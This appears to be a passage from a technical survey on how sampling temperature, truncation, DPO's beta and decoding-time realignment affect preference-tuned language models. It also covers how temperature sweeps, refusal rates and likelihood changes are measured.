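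Lowering the token-level temperature can even make outputs more varied. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two binary digits. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second digit is nearly a coin flip, but after a 0 it is almost always 0. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the entropy of the two-digit output from 1.05 to 1.08 nats, because the model chooses 1 as the first digit more often and the second digit is then harder to predict. The effect is small, and they leave open whether it matters in real language models.

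### One early token or many later ones

A single token near the start of a response can largely determine the rest, because the model predicts each later token from the text before it. Suppose one token determines whether a model opens its answer to an unsafe request with a refusing or a compliant phrase. The model goes on to refuse after 98 per cent of the refusing openings and 3 per cent of the compliant ones.

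If the refusing opening has a probability of 0.45, the model refuses 45 per cent of the time at $T = 1$. If training raises that probability to 0.55, the logit gap between the refusing and complying openings changes by only 0.4, and the refusal rate rises to 55 per cent. Greedy decoding, however, goes from always complying to always refusing, provided that the most likely continuation matches the opening.

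A reward margin does not show where in the response such a change occurred. For a long response, the log-probability gap sums differences across hundreds of tokens, so a change of 0.4 hardly affects the total. A change of 50 spread over later wording might have no effect on whether the model refuses.

Karan and Du connect this kind of dependence to "pivotal tokens" and "critical windows", terms from earlier research for the few tokens that largely determine whether an answer is correct. They argue that token-level sampling is prone to errors at these tokens because a token can be likely on average but lead only to unlikely responses.

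Other behaviours can appear at many points in a response. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of adding an unwanted compliment after each of 20 sentences, independently each time. At $T = 1$, 64 per cent of its responses contain at least one compliment. At $T = 0.5$, the chance per sentence falls to 0.28 per cent, and about 5 per cent of responses contain at least one. Greedy decoding never produces one. Under sampling, a small change in the token probabilities for such behaviours can produce a large change in how often users see them.

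### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many systems sample from only part of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens so they sum to 1. The usual reason, which Grover (2025) gives in *Reliability Under Randomness*, is that very unlikely tokens are unreliable and can make the text degenerate if sampling occasionally picks one.

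This truncation creates a new threshold. In a choice between two tokens, top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ removes the less likely token if its probability is 10 per cent or less, which at $T = 1$ means a logit gap $d$ of about −2.2 or lower. If training raises $d$ from −4 to −2.5, the wanted token's probability grows from 1.8 to 7.6 per cent, but it is still never sampled. At $d = -2$, it is sampled 11.9 per cent of the time.

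Top-k sampling depends on rank instead. With $k = 2$, C's probability could rise from 0.10 to 0.25 in the four-response example without C appearing, as long as two other responses remained more probable. With $k = 1$, top-k sampling is greedy decoding.

DPO often changes probabilities in this tail. In the earlier squeezing example, training pushed down the rarest of four tokens. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ removes that token before and after the step, so the intended change does not show up in the sampled text. The side effect still does, as the top token's rate rises from 87 to 93 per cent.

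The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p truncation also matters. Suppose $d = -2$, $T = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$. If the software applies the temperature first, the wanted token's probability falls from 11.9 to 1.8 per cent, and top-p truncation then removes it. If the software truncates first, it keeps the token, which then appears in 1.8 per cent of samples.

### Why temperature cannot replace beta

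Both $T$ and $\beta$ can make a model's output sharper, and both go by the name "temperature" in places. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, write the trained model as a softmax with temperature $\beta$ over expected future rewards. But the two numbers do different things. The ideal DPO model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, so sampling whole responses from it at temperature $T$ gives

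$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/T}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta T}\right).$$

Training with $\beta T$ in place of $\beta$ would change the reward term in the same way as sampling at temperature $T$, but would leave $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ unchanged. Sampling at a low temperature also sharpens $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which strengthens the reference model's existing tendencies.

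The difference can reverse the result. The table returns to the earlier example with three responses, of which only the second has a reward.

| | First response | Second response (rewarded) | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $\beta = 1$, $T = 1$ | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| $\beta = 1$, $T = 0.5$ | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| $\beta = 0.5$, $T = 1$ | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

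Halving $\beta$ raises the probability of the rewarded response from 0.40 to 0.65, but halving $T$ instead lowers it to 0.37. This is because the first response is still the most likely after training with $\beta = 1$, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely response. Greedy decoding would return the first response every time. Halving $\beta$ and halving $T$ have the same effect only when the reference model gives all the responses equal probability.

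In that special case, a high temperature can undo the sharpening that a small $\beta$ causes. Slocum and colleagues give typical values of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one of two equally likely responses and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal DPO model gives that response 99.9999 per cent of the probability. The log-probability gap is 13.9, so sampling at $T = 10$ would restore the 80–20 split. This is impractical for longer text, because a token-level temperature of 10 would make the output nearly random.

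**Training the temperature in.** Slocum and colleagues instead build a whole-response temperature into the training loss, as do Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*. Both split the KL penalty into an entropy term and a term for staying likely under the reference model, and give each its own weight. With $\tau$ for the built-in temperature, the loss becomes

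$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\tau\,\text{gap}_\theta - \text{gap}_{\text{ref}}]\big).$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. The formula for $\pi_T$, with $\tau$ in place of $T$, gives the ideal model for this loss, so sampling from that model at $T = 1$ matches sampling whole responses from the ideal DPO model at temperature $\tau$.

Omura and colleagues chose values of $\tau$ below 1 because developers often sample at temperatures below 1, and lowering the temperature after training is not guaranteed to be optimal for the training objective. In their experiments based on Mistral 7B, $\tau = 0.95$ raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 28.8 to 30.7 per cent. Sharpening the distribution further, with $\tau = 0.8$, lowered the score to 27.8 per cent.

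Slocum and colleagues used temperatures above 1 to make outputs more diverse. They asked finetuned versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct for two-sentence stories about a doctor. The DPO model reused the same name for the doctor, and at a token-level temperature of 1.4 its stories became more varied but contained many non-words. Training with $\tau = 2$ gave similar variety with much less damage. One likely reason is that a high token-level temperature makes a bad choice more likely at every step, and the model then has to continue from it.

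### Changing beta after training

Neither a token-level nor a built-in temperature changes $\beta$ alone. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to do so without retraining. Their method, DeRa, combines the trained model and the reference model while generating text. The derivation starts from the ideal model for a given $\beta$, whose probability ratio to the reference model is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Raising that ratio to a power $\lambda$ gives $\exp(\lambda r/\beta)$, which is the reward term for a beta of $\beta/\lambda$. It follows that

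$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The reward itself has dropped out, so the two models are enough. As with temperature, normalising over whole responses is impossible in practice. DeRa therefore applies the formula one token at a time, by mixing the logits $z$ of the two models:

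$$z_\lambda = \lambda\, z_\theta + (1 - \lambda)\, z_{\text{ref}}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the reference model, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained one. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained model, which corresponds to using a smaller beta than in training.

In a choice between two tokens, $\lambda$ multiplies the change that training made to the logit gap. In the table's example, training raised $d$ from −2 to −0.5.

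| $\lambda$ | Equivalent beta | Logit gap | Rate at $T = 1$ | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | −2 | 11.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | $2\beta$ | −1.25 | 22.3% | 0% |
| 1 | $\beta$ | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0% |
| 2 | $\beta/2$ | +1 | 73.1% | 100% |

Doubling $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 changes the model's top choice, which changing the temperature $T$ cannot do. Halving $T$ instead would reduce the rate to 26.9 per cent.

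Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models retrained at each value of beta. In one test, they used reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$ to train T5-Large, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. They then varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to betas from 0.2 to 0.01, and had a PaLM 2 model judge summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates were close to those of the retrained models, even when $\lambda$ was above 1. With both methods, a beta smaller than 0.1 worked better. Developers could therefore use DeRa to find a promising beta, then retrain only at that value.

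The evidence for DPO itself is less direct. Liu and colleagues applied DeRa to Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, but their main demonstration is a single prompt asking how to make a fake credit card. At $\lambda = 0$ the model gave instructions. At $\lambda = 1/6$ its reply expressed disapproval but still included a general overview, and at $\lambda = 1$ it advised against the idea. At $\lambda = 10$ the reply was a stronger warning in partly garbled text. They also report that $\lambda$ controlled the degree of alignment in tests on MT-Bench.

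The formula is exact only if the trained model is the ideal one for its beta, and a DPO run may stop well before reaching it. Even then, $\lambda$ scales every change that training made to the logits, including harmful ones. In the four-response example, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 would cut Model 3's rate of good responses at $T = 1$ from 19 to 5 per cent and raise Model 2's from 75 to 96 per cent.

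DeRa doubles the time and memory needed for decoding because both models have to process every token. Averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits avoids the extra time and memory, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse.

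## What happens when tuned models are tested at several temperatures

A lower temperature favours likely responses, so it improves a model's output only if those are also its better ones. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that a judge prefers response $y$ to a fixed competitor. When the temperature applies to whole responses, the win rate changes with the inverse temperature at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[w(y)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_T\big(w(y),\, \log \pi(y \mid x)\big).$$

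If likelier responses tend to win more often, the covariance is positive and the win rate rises as the temperature falls. In the earlier four-response example, where a good response counts as a win, the covariance at $T = 1$ is 0.14 for Model 2 and −0.29 for Model 3. The formula is only a guide for long responses with a token-level temperature, so a temperature sweep, which tests one model at several temperatures, gives a rough indication of whether a judge prefers the model's likelier responses.

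### Summaries

In an early test in the original 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's reference summaries. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61 per cent of comparisons, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, won about 57 per cent. PPO's win rate fell more than DPO's as the temperature rose.

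In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They compared DPO, PPO and their own method with one another at temperatures of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.25, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. DPO again improved as the temperature fell, but PPO got worse.

Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO did worse at low temperatures because it trains on responses sampled at temperature 1. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so it is not tied to one sampling temperature in this way. This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit the 2023 sweep, in which PPO did best at temperature 0.

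The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because they compared PPO's summaries with different opponents. The 2023 study used a fixed set of summaries, while the 2025 study used summaries from other trained models, whose output also changes with temperature. In the 2025 study, PPO's summaries could therefore have improved and still lost more often, if the other models' summaries improved more.

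In an invented example, each model's summaries have an average quality score, and the Bradley-Terry model converts differences in score into win rates. The reference summaries always score 0.5. As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.25, DPO's score rises from 0 to 0.8 and PPO's from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Comparison | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO against the reference summaries | 37.8% | 57.4% |
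| PPO against the reference summaries | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| PPO against DPO | 59.9% | 45.0% |

PPO does better against the fixed opponent but worse against DPO, even though its own summaries only improved. A head-to-head comparison therefore cannot show which model changed.

In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) again used GPT-J and compared its summaries with the preferred summaries in TL;DR. They tested DPO and several variants, including their own, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a wider family of losses. Lower temperatures gave higher win rates, as in the 2023 sweep, and BPO had the highest win rate at every temperature. At temperature 0.25, DPO won 47.0 per cent of comparisons with the preferred summaries and BPO won 61.0 per cent.

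These figures come from 100 test posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of summaries in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The standard error is about 5 points if the two verdicts on a pair always agree, and about 3.5 if they are independent. BPO's 14-point lead is therefore fairly clear, but a difference of a few points between neighbouring temperatures would not be.

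DPO's 47 per cent at temperature 0.25 is also far below the 61 per cent that Rafailov and colleagues reported at temperature 0. Both studies trained GPT-J on the same task, and Kim and colleagues took their value of $\beta$ from the 2023 paper. The small difference in temperature is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the studies also used different opponents and may have used different versions of GPT-4. Win rates from different papers therefore should not be plotted on one curve, even when the model and dataset match.

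### Dialogue and general instructions

The pattern is less clear for dialogue. In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and two other methods. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, and RPO, their own method, also contrasts responses to different but related prompts. A GPT-4 judge compared 256 responses from each model with the dataset's preferred ones.

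| Temperature | DPO | KTO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.26% | 61.13% | 78.52% |
| 0.3 | 70.70% | 57.81% | 72.48% |
| 0.7 | 72.65% | 60.94% | 75.39% |

DPO's win rate varies little with temperature. Its highest and lowest values differ by about five wins in 256 comparisons, or 2 percentage points. Yin and colleagues give no error bars, but the standard error of a win rate near 72 per cent is about 2.8 points at this sample size. If the comparisons were independent, the win rates at two temperatures would have to differ by nearly 8 points to be two standard errors apart. Using the same prompts at each temperature can make the test more sensitive, but the published averages do not show how many individual verdicts changed. The sweep therefore rules out a large effect of temperature between 0 and 0.7, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

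In the same experiments, $\beta$ affected DPO's win rate much more than temperature did. At temperature 0, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.8 cut the win rate from 72.26 to 58.59 per cent, a drop of nearly 14 points, compared with a range of 2 points across the temperatures.

RPO's lead over DPO also varied with temperature. It was 6.3 points at temperature 0, but only 1.8 at 0.3 and 2.7 at 0.7. Yin and colleagues used temperature 0 in all their other experiments, including those in which they chose RPO's settings. This may have favoured RPO at that temperature, though the differences are small enough that chance could also explain them.

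Kim and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset, HH-RLHF. They trained Pythia 2.8B on it and sampled responses at temperature 1.0, which they say generally gave the best win rate. So in their work, a low temperature helped with summaries and a high one with dialogue. The dialogue result does not contradict the flat result from Yin and colleagues, who stopped at 0.7 and used a larger and much stronger model. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same data and found that temperature made little difference to the ranking of the methods, with DPO ahead of PPO at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.25.

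Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, tested models at several temperatures on AlpacaEval 2, which has broader instructions. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with their own method, MPO, which extends the DPO loss from a pair of responses to a preferred set and a dispreferred set. MPO's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was highest with greedy decoding, at about 20.5 per cent, and fell as the temperature rose, but it stayed above DPO's at every temperature tested.

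The highest win rate in a temperature sweep tends to overstate the true rate, because it is the largest of several noisy estimates. Suppose the true win rate is the same at five temperatures, and each independent estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The highest estimate will then exceed the true rate by 3.5 points on average. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so its estimates are more precise. Gupta and colleagues report standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points for related models on this benchmark, so a drop of 1 or 2 points from the peak would still be weak evidence of a real decline.

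The next table sets the sweeps side by side.

| Study | Model | Task | Effect of a lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J | TL;DR summaries | DPO and PPO both did best at 0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia 1B | TL;DR summaries | DPO improved and PPO worsened against other methods |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-J | TL;DR summaries | Win rates rose |
| Yin and colleagues | Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF dialogue | No clear change for DPO between 0.7 and 0 |
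| Kim and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | HH-RLHF dialogue | Win rates were generally best at 1.0 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | MPO did best at 0 |

Differences in task may explain part of the disagreement. A summary has to match a given text, and an unlikely token can easily introduce an error. A conversational reply has many acceptable forms, and the most likely one may be short or bland. The covariance between likelihood and winning would then be positive for summaries and closer to zero, or negative, for dialogue. None of the sweeps tests this directly, and they also differ in their models, training settings and judges.

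All of these models are also small by 2026 standards, and most of the sweeps test only one training run per method. The sweeps are therefore better evidence that the best temperature varies than of its value for a current model.

### What a win rate leaves out

A judge's verdict depends on a response's length as well as its quality, and temperature can affect both. Sampling can end a response early or miss the point where it would have ended, which changes its length. If judges tend to prefer longer answers, part of the change in their verdicts across temperatures may come from changes in average length.

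Length can have a large effect on win rates. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with several preference methods and compared the resulting models with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Correcting for length changed one method's win rate from 53.9 to 75.9 per cent, whereas no method's win rate varied by more than about 6 points in the sweep by Yin and colleagues. Yin and colleagues corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 but used plain win rates on TL;DR and HH-RLHF.

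The judge's instructions also affect the results. For summaries, Xu and colleagues told the judge to prefer the shorter one if it was clear and kept the main idea, to counter its known bias toward long answers. A method whose summaries get longer at low temperatures would therefore lose, even if they became more accurate. Some of the PPO summaries in the paper copy whole sentences from the post, which such a judge would penalise. For dialogue, the judge only had to pick the more helpful response.

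The average win rate can also stay the same across temperatures while results on individual prompts change. If a model wins 184 of 256 comparisons at each of two temperatures, it may have won on the same prompts both times, or it may have gained 40 wins and lost 40 others. The model's behaviour depends heavily on temperature only in the second case, but its win rate is the same in both.

### The missing link to likelihood and margin

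Ideally, a temperature sweep would also report the same model's reward margin and the absolute likelihood it assigns to the preferred responses. One could then check, for example, whether models with more likelihood displacement gain or lose more when the temperature falls. Gupta and colleagues come close by plotting reward margins during Mistral 7B training alongside their sweep, and MPO's margin stays above those of competing methods. However, the margin doesn't show whether the preferred response's likelihood rose or fell, so these plots can't connect the temperature curve to displacement.

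Kim and colleagues also report the entropy of the trained model's own responses. They sampled five responses per prompt from Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and computed the entropy from the token probabilities.

| Model | Entropy | Win rate against preferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.51 | 33.5% |
| DPO | 2.80 | 48.5% |
| Best version of BPO | 3.01 | 57.0% |

DPO lowered the entropy and made the model's responses to the same prompt overlap more in wording. This fits the squeezing account of displacement better than the smoothing account and, unlike Ren and Sutherland's greedy score, it comes from text the model generated itself. However, only one fairly small model was measured, and entropy can fall for reasons other than squeezing, such as a reward that favours a narrow style.

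BPO had both a higher win rate and higher entropy than DPO, so the loss of variety was not simply a necessary consequence of improving the responses.

Lower entropy also makes a temperature sweep harder to interpret. The covariance formula limits the slope of the win rate to half the standard deviation of the log-probability across responses, because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most one half. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, its log-probability hardly varies, so the curve is flat whether its likelier responses are better, worse or no different. Yin and colleagues' flat result for DPO could therefore mean that likelihood and quality are unrelated, or that training had left too little variety for the temperature to matter.

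### Refusals and rare failures

Safety tests usually count how often a model shows a defined behaviour, such as complying with a request it should refuse. Unlike a win rate, this rate does not mix quality with length, but temperature can affect it in ways that an average hides. Razin and colleagues measured all their refusal rates at temperature 0.7, so their results cannot show such effects.

In the earlier case where one token decides between a wanted and an unwanted response, the probability of an unwanted response to a given prompt is $\sigma(d/T)$, where $d$ is now the logit of the unwanted option minus that of the wanted one. How temperature changes the average rate of unwanted responses depends on how $d$ varies across prompts.

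Two hypothetical models show this. In the first, $d$ is 2 for 10% of prompts and −6 for the rest. In the second, $d$ is −3 for every prompt. The table gives the share of single responses that are unwanted and the share of prompts with at least one unwanted response in 100 samples.

| | Greedy | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, single responses | 10.0% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| First model, any of 100 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 29.7% |
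| Second model, single responses | 0% | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| Second model, any of 100 | 0% | 21.9% | 99.2% |

The first model's average failure rate stays nearly flat as the temperature rises, and even falls slightly. Prompts that always failed under greedy decoding sometimes succeed at higher temperatures, which offsets the occasional failures on prompts that always succeeded. Temperature can therefore affect individual prompts even when the average barely changes. The second model has no prompts that always failed under greedy decoding, so its average failure rate can only rise.

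The rows for 100 samples use a stricter way of counting, in which a prompt fails if any of its $k$ responses is unwanted. If each response is unwanted with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a prompt fails is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent and $k$ is 100, the probability that all 100 responses are acceptable is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent. The prompt therefore fails 63 per cent of the time, although a user who asks once has only a 1 per cent chance of an unwanted response. Reporting 63 per cent as the failure rate without giving $k$ would exaggerate that user's risk more than 60-fold.

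The inflation also depends on how failures are spread across prompts. In each of the following cases, 1 per cent of all single responses are unwanted.

| How the failures are spread | Any of 100 |
|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 63% |
| A tenth of prompts fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 10% |
| One prompt in a hundred always fails, the rest never | 1% |

The any-of-100 result is highest when failures are spread evenly across prompts. The same average failure rate can produce a result anywhere from 1 to 63 per cent, so readers need the counts for each prompt to recover the single-response rate. A higher temperature tends to spread failures over more prompts, so it can raise the any-of-$k$ result even when single responses are no worse, as in the first invented model.

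Counting this way also distorts comparisons of a model before and after training. If every prompt's failure rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent, training has removed three-fifths of the unwanted responses, but the share of prompts with at least one failure in 100 responses falls only from 99.4 to 86.7 per cent. If the rate instead falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, that share falls much further, from 39.4 to 9.5 per cent, even though the failure rate has fallen by far fewer percentage points.

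The any-of-$k$ figure is useful when a model will answer the same question thousands of times. The company running it may want to know whether an unwanted answer will ever occur, and even a single-response rate of 0.1 per cent can be too high. Under greedy decoding, the any-of-$k$ and single-response rates are equal, at least if the software is fully deterministic, because all $k$ responses to a prompt are identical. A greedy result therefore cannot replace an any-of-$k$ result at a higher temperature. The second invented model never fails under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 nearly every prompt produces at least one failure in 100 attempts.

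## How to measure likelihood, margin and behaviour together

A study that connects likelihood with behaviour, as the published temperature sweeps do not, needs the trained model, its reference model and a set of preference pairs, some of which stayed out of training. It can proceed as follows:

1. Score both responses in each pair under the two models.
2. Score other responses to the same prompts, such as paraphrases and answers with the opposite meaning.
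3. Generate new responses from both models, greedily and at several temperatures, and count how often the behaviour under study occurs.

Ren and Sutherland scored their 500 prompts every 25 updates, or every 100 training examples. Regular scoring can catch a temporary change, like the brief rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B.

### Scoring the preference pairs

To score a response, software runs the prompt and response through the model in one pass and records the log-probabilities of the response tokens only. The sums of these values for the preferred and rejected responses, under both the trained model and the reference model, are enough to calculate the log-probability gap, reward margin, ranking accuracy and reward accuracy. Storing the individual token values is also useful because they show where in a response a change occurred.

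Training pairs and held-out pairs need separate results. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement on the training pairs. Held-out pairs show whether what the model learned extends to new comparisons. For both sets, it is useful to report the share of preferred responses that lost likelihood as well as the average change, since a few severe drops can dominate the average.

**Reading a change in nats.** Suppose a preferred response of 200 tokens loses 10 nats. The average loss is 0.05 nats per token, equivalent to each token becoming about 5 per cent less likely, and the whole response is about 22,000 times less likely. Neither figure shows what users will see, because the exact response was almost certainly too rare to appear even before training. The average can also hide a change in a single token. If one token lost all 10 nats and the other 199 stayed the same, the model is now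 much less likely to produce that word or phrase at that point, but its general style may not have changed at all.

Length normalisation divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens, which makes responses of different lengths easier to compare. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) uses this average for that purpose. Normalising can also change which response in a pair scores higher.

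| | Preferred (200 tokens) | Dispreferred (20 tokens) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −90 | −14 | −76 |
| Trained model | −100 | −20 | −80 |
| Change | −10 | −6 | −4 |
| Trained model, per token | −0.50 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| Change, per token | −0.05 | −0.30 | +0.25 |

When whole responses are scored, the trained model ranks the pair wrongly and the margin has fallen to −0.4 at $\beta = 0.1$, but when the scores are calculated per token, it ranks the pair correctly and the margin is positive. On AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracies for four published models of 40 to 42 per cent with whole responses, which is below chance, and 53 to 54 per cent with length normalisation, which is above chance.

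A study should calculate the margin the same way the loss does, summing token log-probabilities for ordinary DPO and averaging them for length-normalised DPO. For ranking accuracy, it can report both the summed and averaged versions, along with the average lengths of the preferred and dispreferred responses.

The average drop in log-probability per token over a dataset also depends on how responses are weighted. If a 20-token response drops by 2 nats and a 400-token response drops by 4, the average of the two per-token drops is 0.055 nats. Dividing the total drop by the total number of tokens gives 0.014, because the long response then counts 20 times as much as the short one.

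### Scoring responses outside the pairs

Finding out where lost probability went requires scoring other responses to the same prompts. Paraphrases of the preferred response are the most direct test of whether displacement is benign. If the recorded wording becomes less likely while several paraphrases become more likely, the model has probably kept the meaning and changed the wording.

If one language model writes all the paraphrases, a change in their likelihood may reflect that model's style rather than their meaning. When Ren and Sutherland examined how training on one response affects others, the model they trained treated all of ChatGPT's responses as very similar, however different their meanings. They suggest that the phrases a language model tends to use act as a fingerprint. Using two or three writers, and paraphrasing the dispreferred response as well, helps to separate style from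 meaning.

The likelihood of the reference model's greedy output shows whether training has reinforced what the model already favoured. If this output becomes more likely while most other probes become less likely, the result fits the squeezing effect. The reference model should generate the output freely, unlike Ren and Sutherland's greedy score, which is computed along the preferred response.

The trained model's greedy output needs more care, because selecting it by the trained model's own probabilities favours a gain. For one-token answers, the trained model's top choice always gains at least as much log-probability as the reference model's top choice, because each is the most probable answer under its own model. A large gain is therefore weak evidence about training, and the text of the answer is more informative. For long responses the rule holds only roughly, since greedy decoding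 may miss the most likely response.

Answers that mean the opposite of the preferred response test for catastrophic displacement. If the preferred response refuses a request, the probes should include answers that comply, in more than one style. A few unrelated sentences are useful for comparison. If they lose as much likelihood as everything else, the model now assigns less probability to ordinary text in general, as Pythia-410M did in *Gradient-Gated DPO*.

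For short answers, one can add up the probabilities of all the spellings with the same meaning. Suppose "Yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.20 while its lower-case and spaced versions rise from 0.20 to 0.65 in total. The preferred token has lost two-thirds of its probability, but the model now answers yes 85 per cent of the time instead of 80. Long answers have far too many wordings to add up. A few probes show only the direction of a change, so its size has to be measured from generated text.

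### Generating responses under several settings

Each model should answer every prompt once with greedy decoding and many times at several temperatures, including 1 and the temperature the finished product will use. At temperature 1, top-p should be 1 and top-k should be off, because otherwise the samples won't follow the probabilities from the scoring steps. The trained and reference models need the same prompts, instructions, sampling settings and maximum length.

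In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine tests that try to make models misbehave. They treat each measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the prompts, the decoding settings, the definition of the behaviour and the rule for counting it. Two rates are comparable only if these probabilities are comparable. For example, suppose the rate before training is the share of single responses that show the behaviour, and the rate after training is the share of prompts where at least one of 100 responses does. Comparing the two would not show the effect of training.

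They also tested 100 prompts from MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests, at a range of temperatures. The average success rate for single attempts was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts varied much more as the temperature rose. A results file should therefore keep the count for every prompt.

Labels also contain errors, whether they come from a person, a program or another language model. Suppose a judge model catches 90 per cent of unwanted responses and wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable ones. If training cuts the true rate of unwanted responses from 5 to 1 per cent, the measured rate falls only from 6.4 to 2.9 per cent. Hand-checking a sample of labels on responses from before and after training gives an estimate of the judge's error rates and shows whether they differ for the trained model's new style.

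When responses sampled from the trained model at temperature 1 are scored under both models, the average of $\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ estimates the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model. The average of $-\ell_\theta(y)$ estimates the entropy of the trained model's responses, which helps to tell squeezing from smoothing.

### When the first token is enough

For some behaviours, the probability of the first token can replace sampling. If the whole answer is one token, such as "yes" or "no", a single pass gives its exact probability, and one can then calculate its rate at any other temperature. This is especially helpful for rare answers, because one would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

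If the answer continues after its first token, the rate of a behaviour is

$$\sum_v p(v)\, r(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of first token $v$ and $r(v)$ is the share of responses starting with $v$ that show the behaviour. The first token is a good substitute only if $r(v)$ is close to 0 or 1 for all the likely tokens and training leaves it there.

In the earlier example, 98 per cent of refusing openings and 3 per cent of compliant ones led to refusals. If training raises the probability of a refusing opening from 0.45 to 0.55, but only 60 per cent of these openings now lead to a refusal, the first-token probe shows a rise of 10 percentage points even though the actual refusal rate has fallen from 46 to 34 per cent.

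Many multiple-choice tests compare only the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first token. A chat model may put nearly all its probability on "I" or "The" instead, so the test compares the small probabilities left over. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this method badly misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models, especially on sensitive topics where they were likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the question than first-token answers. The two methods were about equally robust for a version of Mistral, the one tested model whose first token usually matched its written answer.

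More recent models can be even more certain of their first token, even when that token has little effect on whether the answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their answers with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and measured the accuracy of the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base version of Gemma4-31B was right 70 per cent of the time after its top token and 55 per cent after the 20th. The instruction-tuned version gave its top token a probability of 0.995 and the 20th about 0.0000003, yet its accuracy was nearly the same after all 20, so a large change in the first token's probability would barely affect that model's accuracy.

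The same method can test whether a probe is suitable by forcing each likely first token, sampling several continuations and estimating $r(v)$. The test has to cover both the reference and the trained model, since DPO can change the continuations as well as the first tokens.

### How uncertain the rates are

If a behaviour never appears in $n$ independent samples, its rate could still be above zero. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which zero events would have a 5 per cent chance:

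$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero events in 100 samples is consistent with a true rate as high as about 3 per cent, and zero in 1,000 with a rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. A fall from two events in 100 samples before training to none in 100 afterwards is weak evidence of improvement. If the true rate were still 2 per cent, 100 samples would contain no events 13 per cent of the time.

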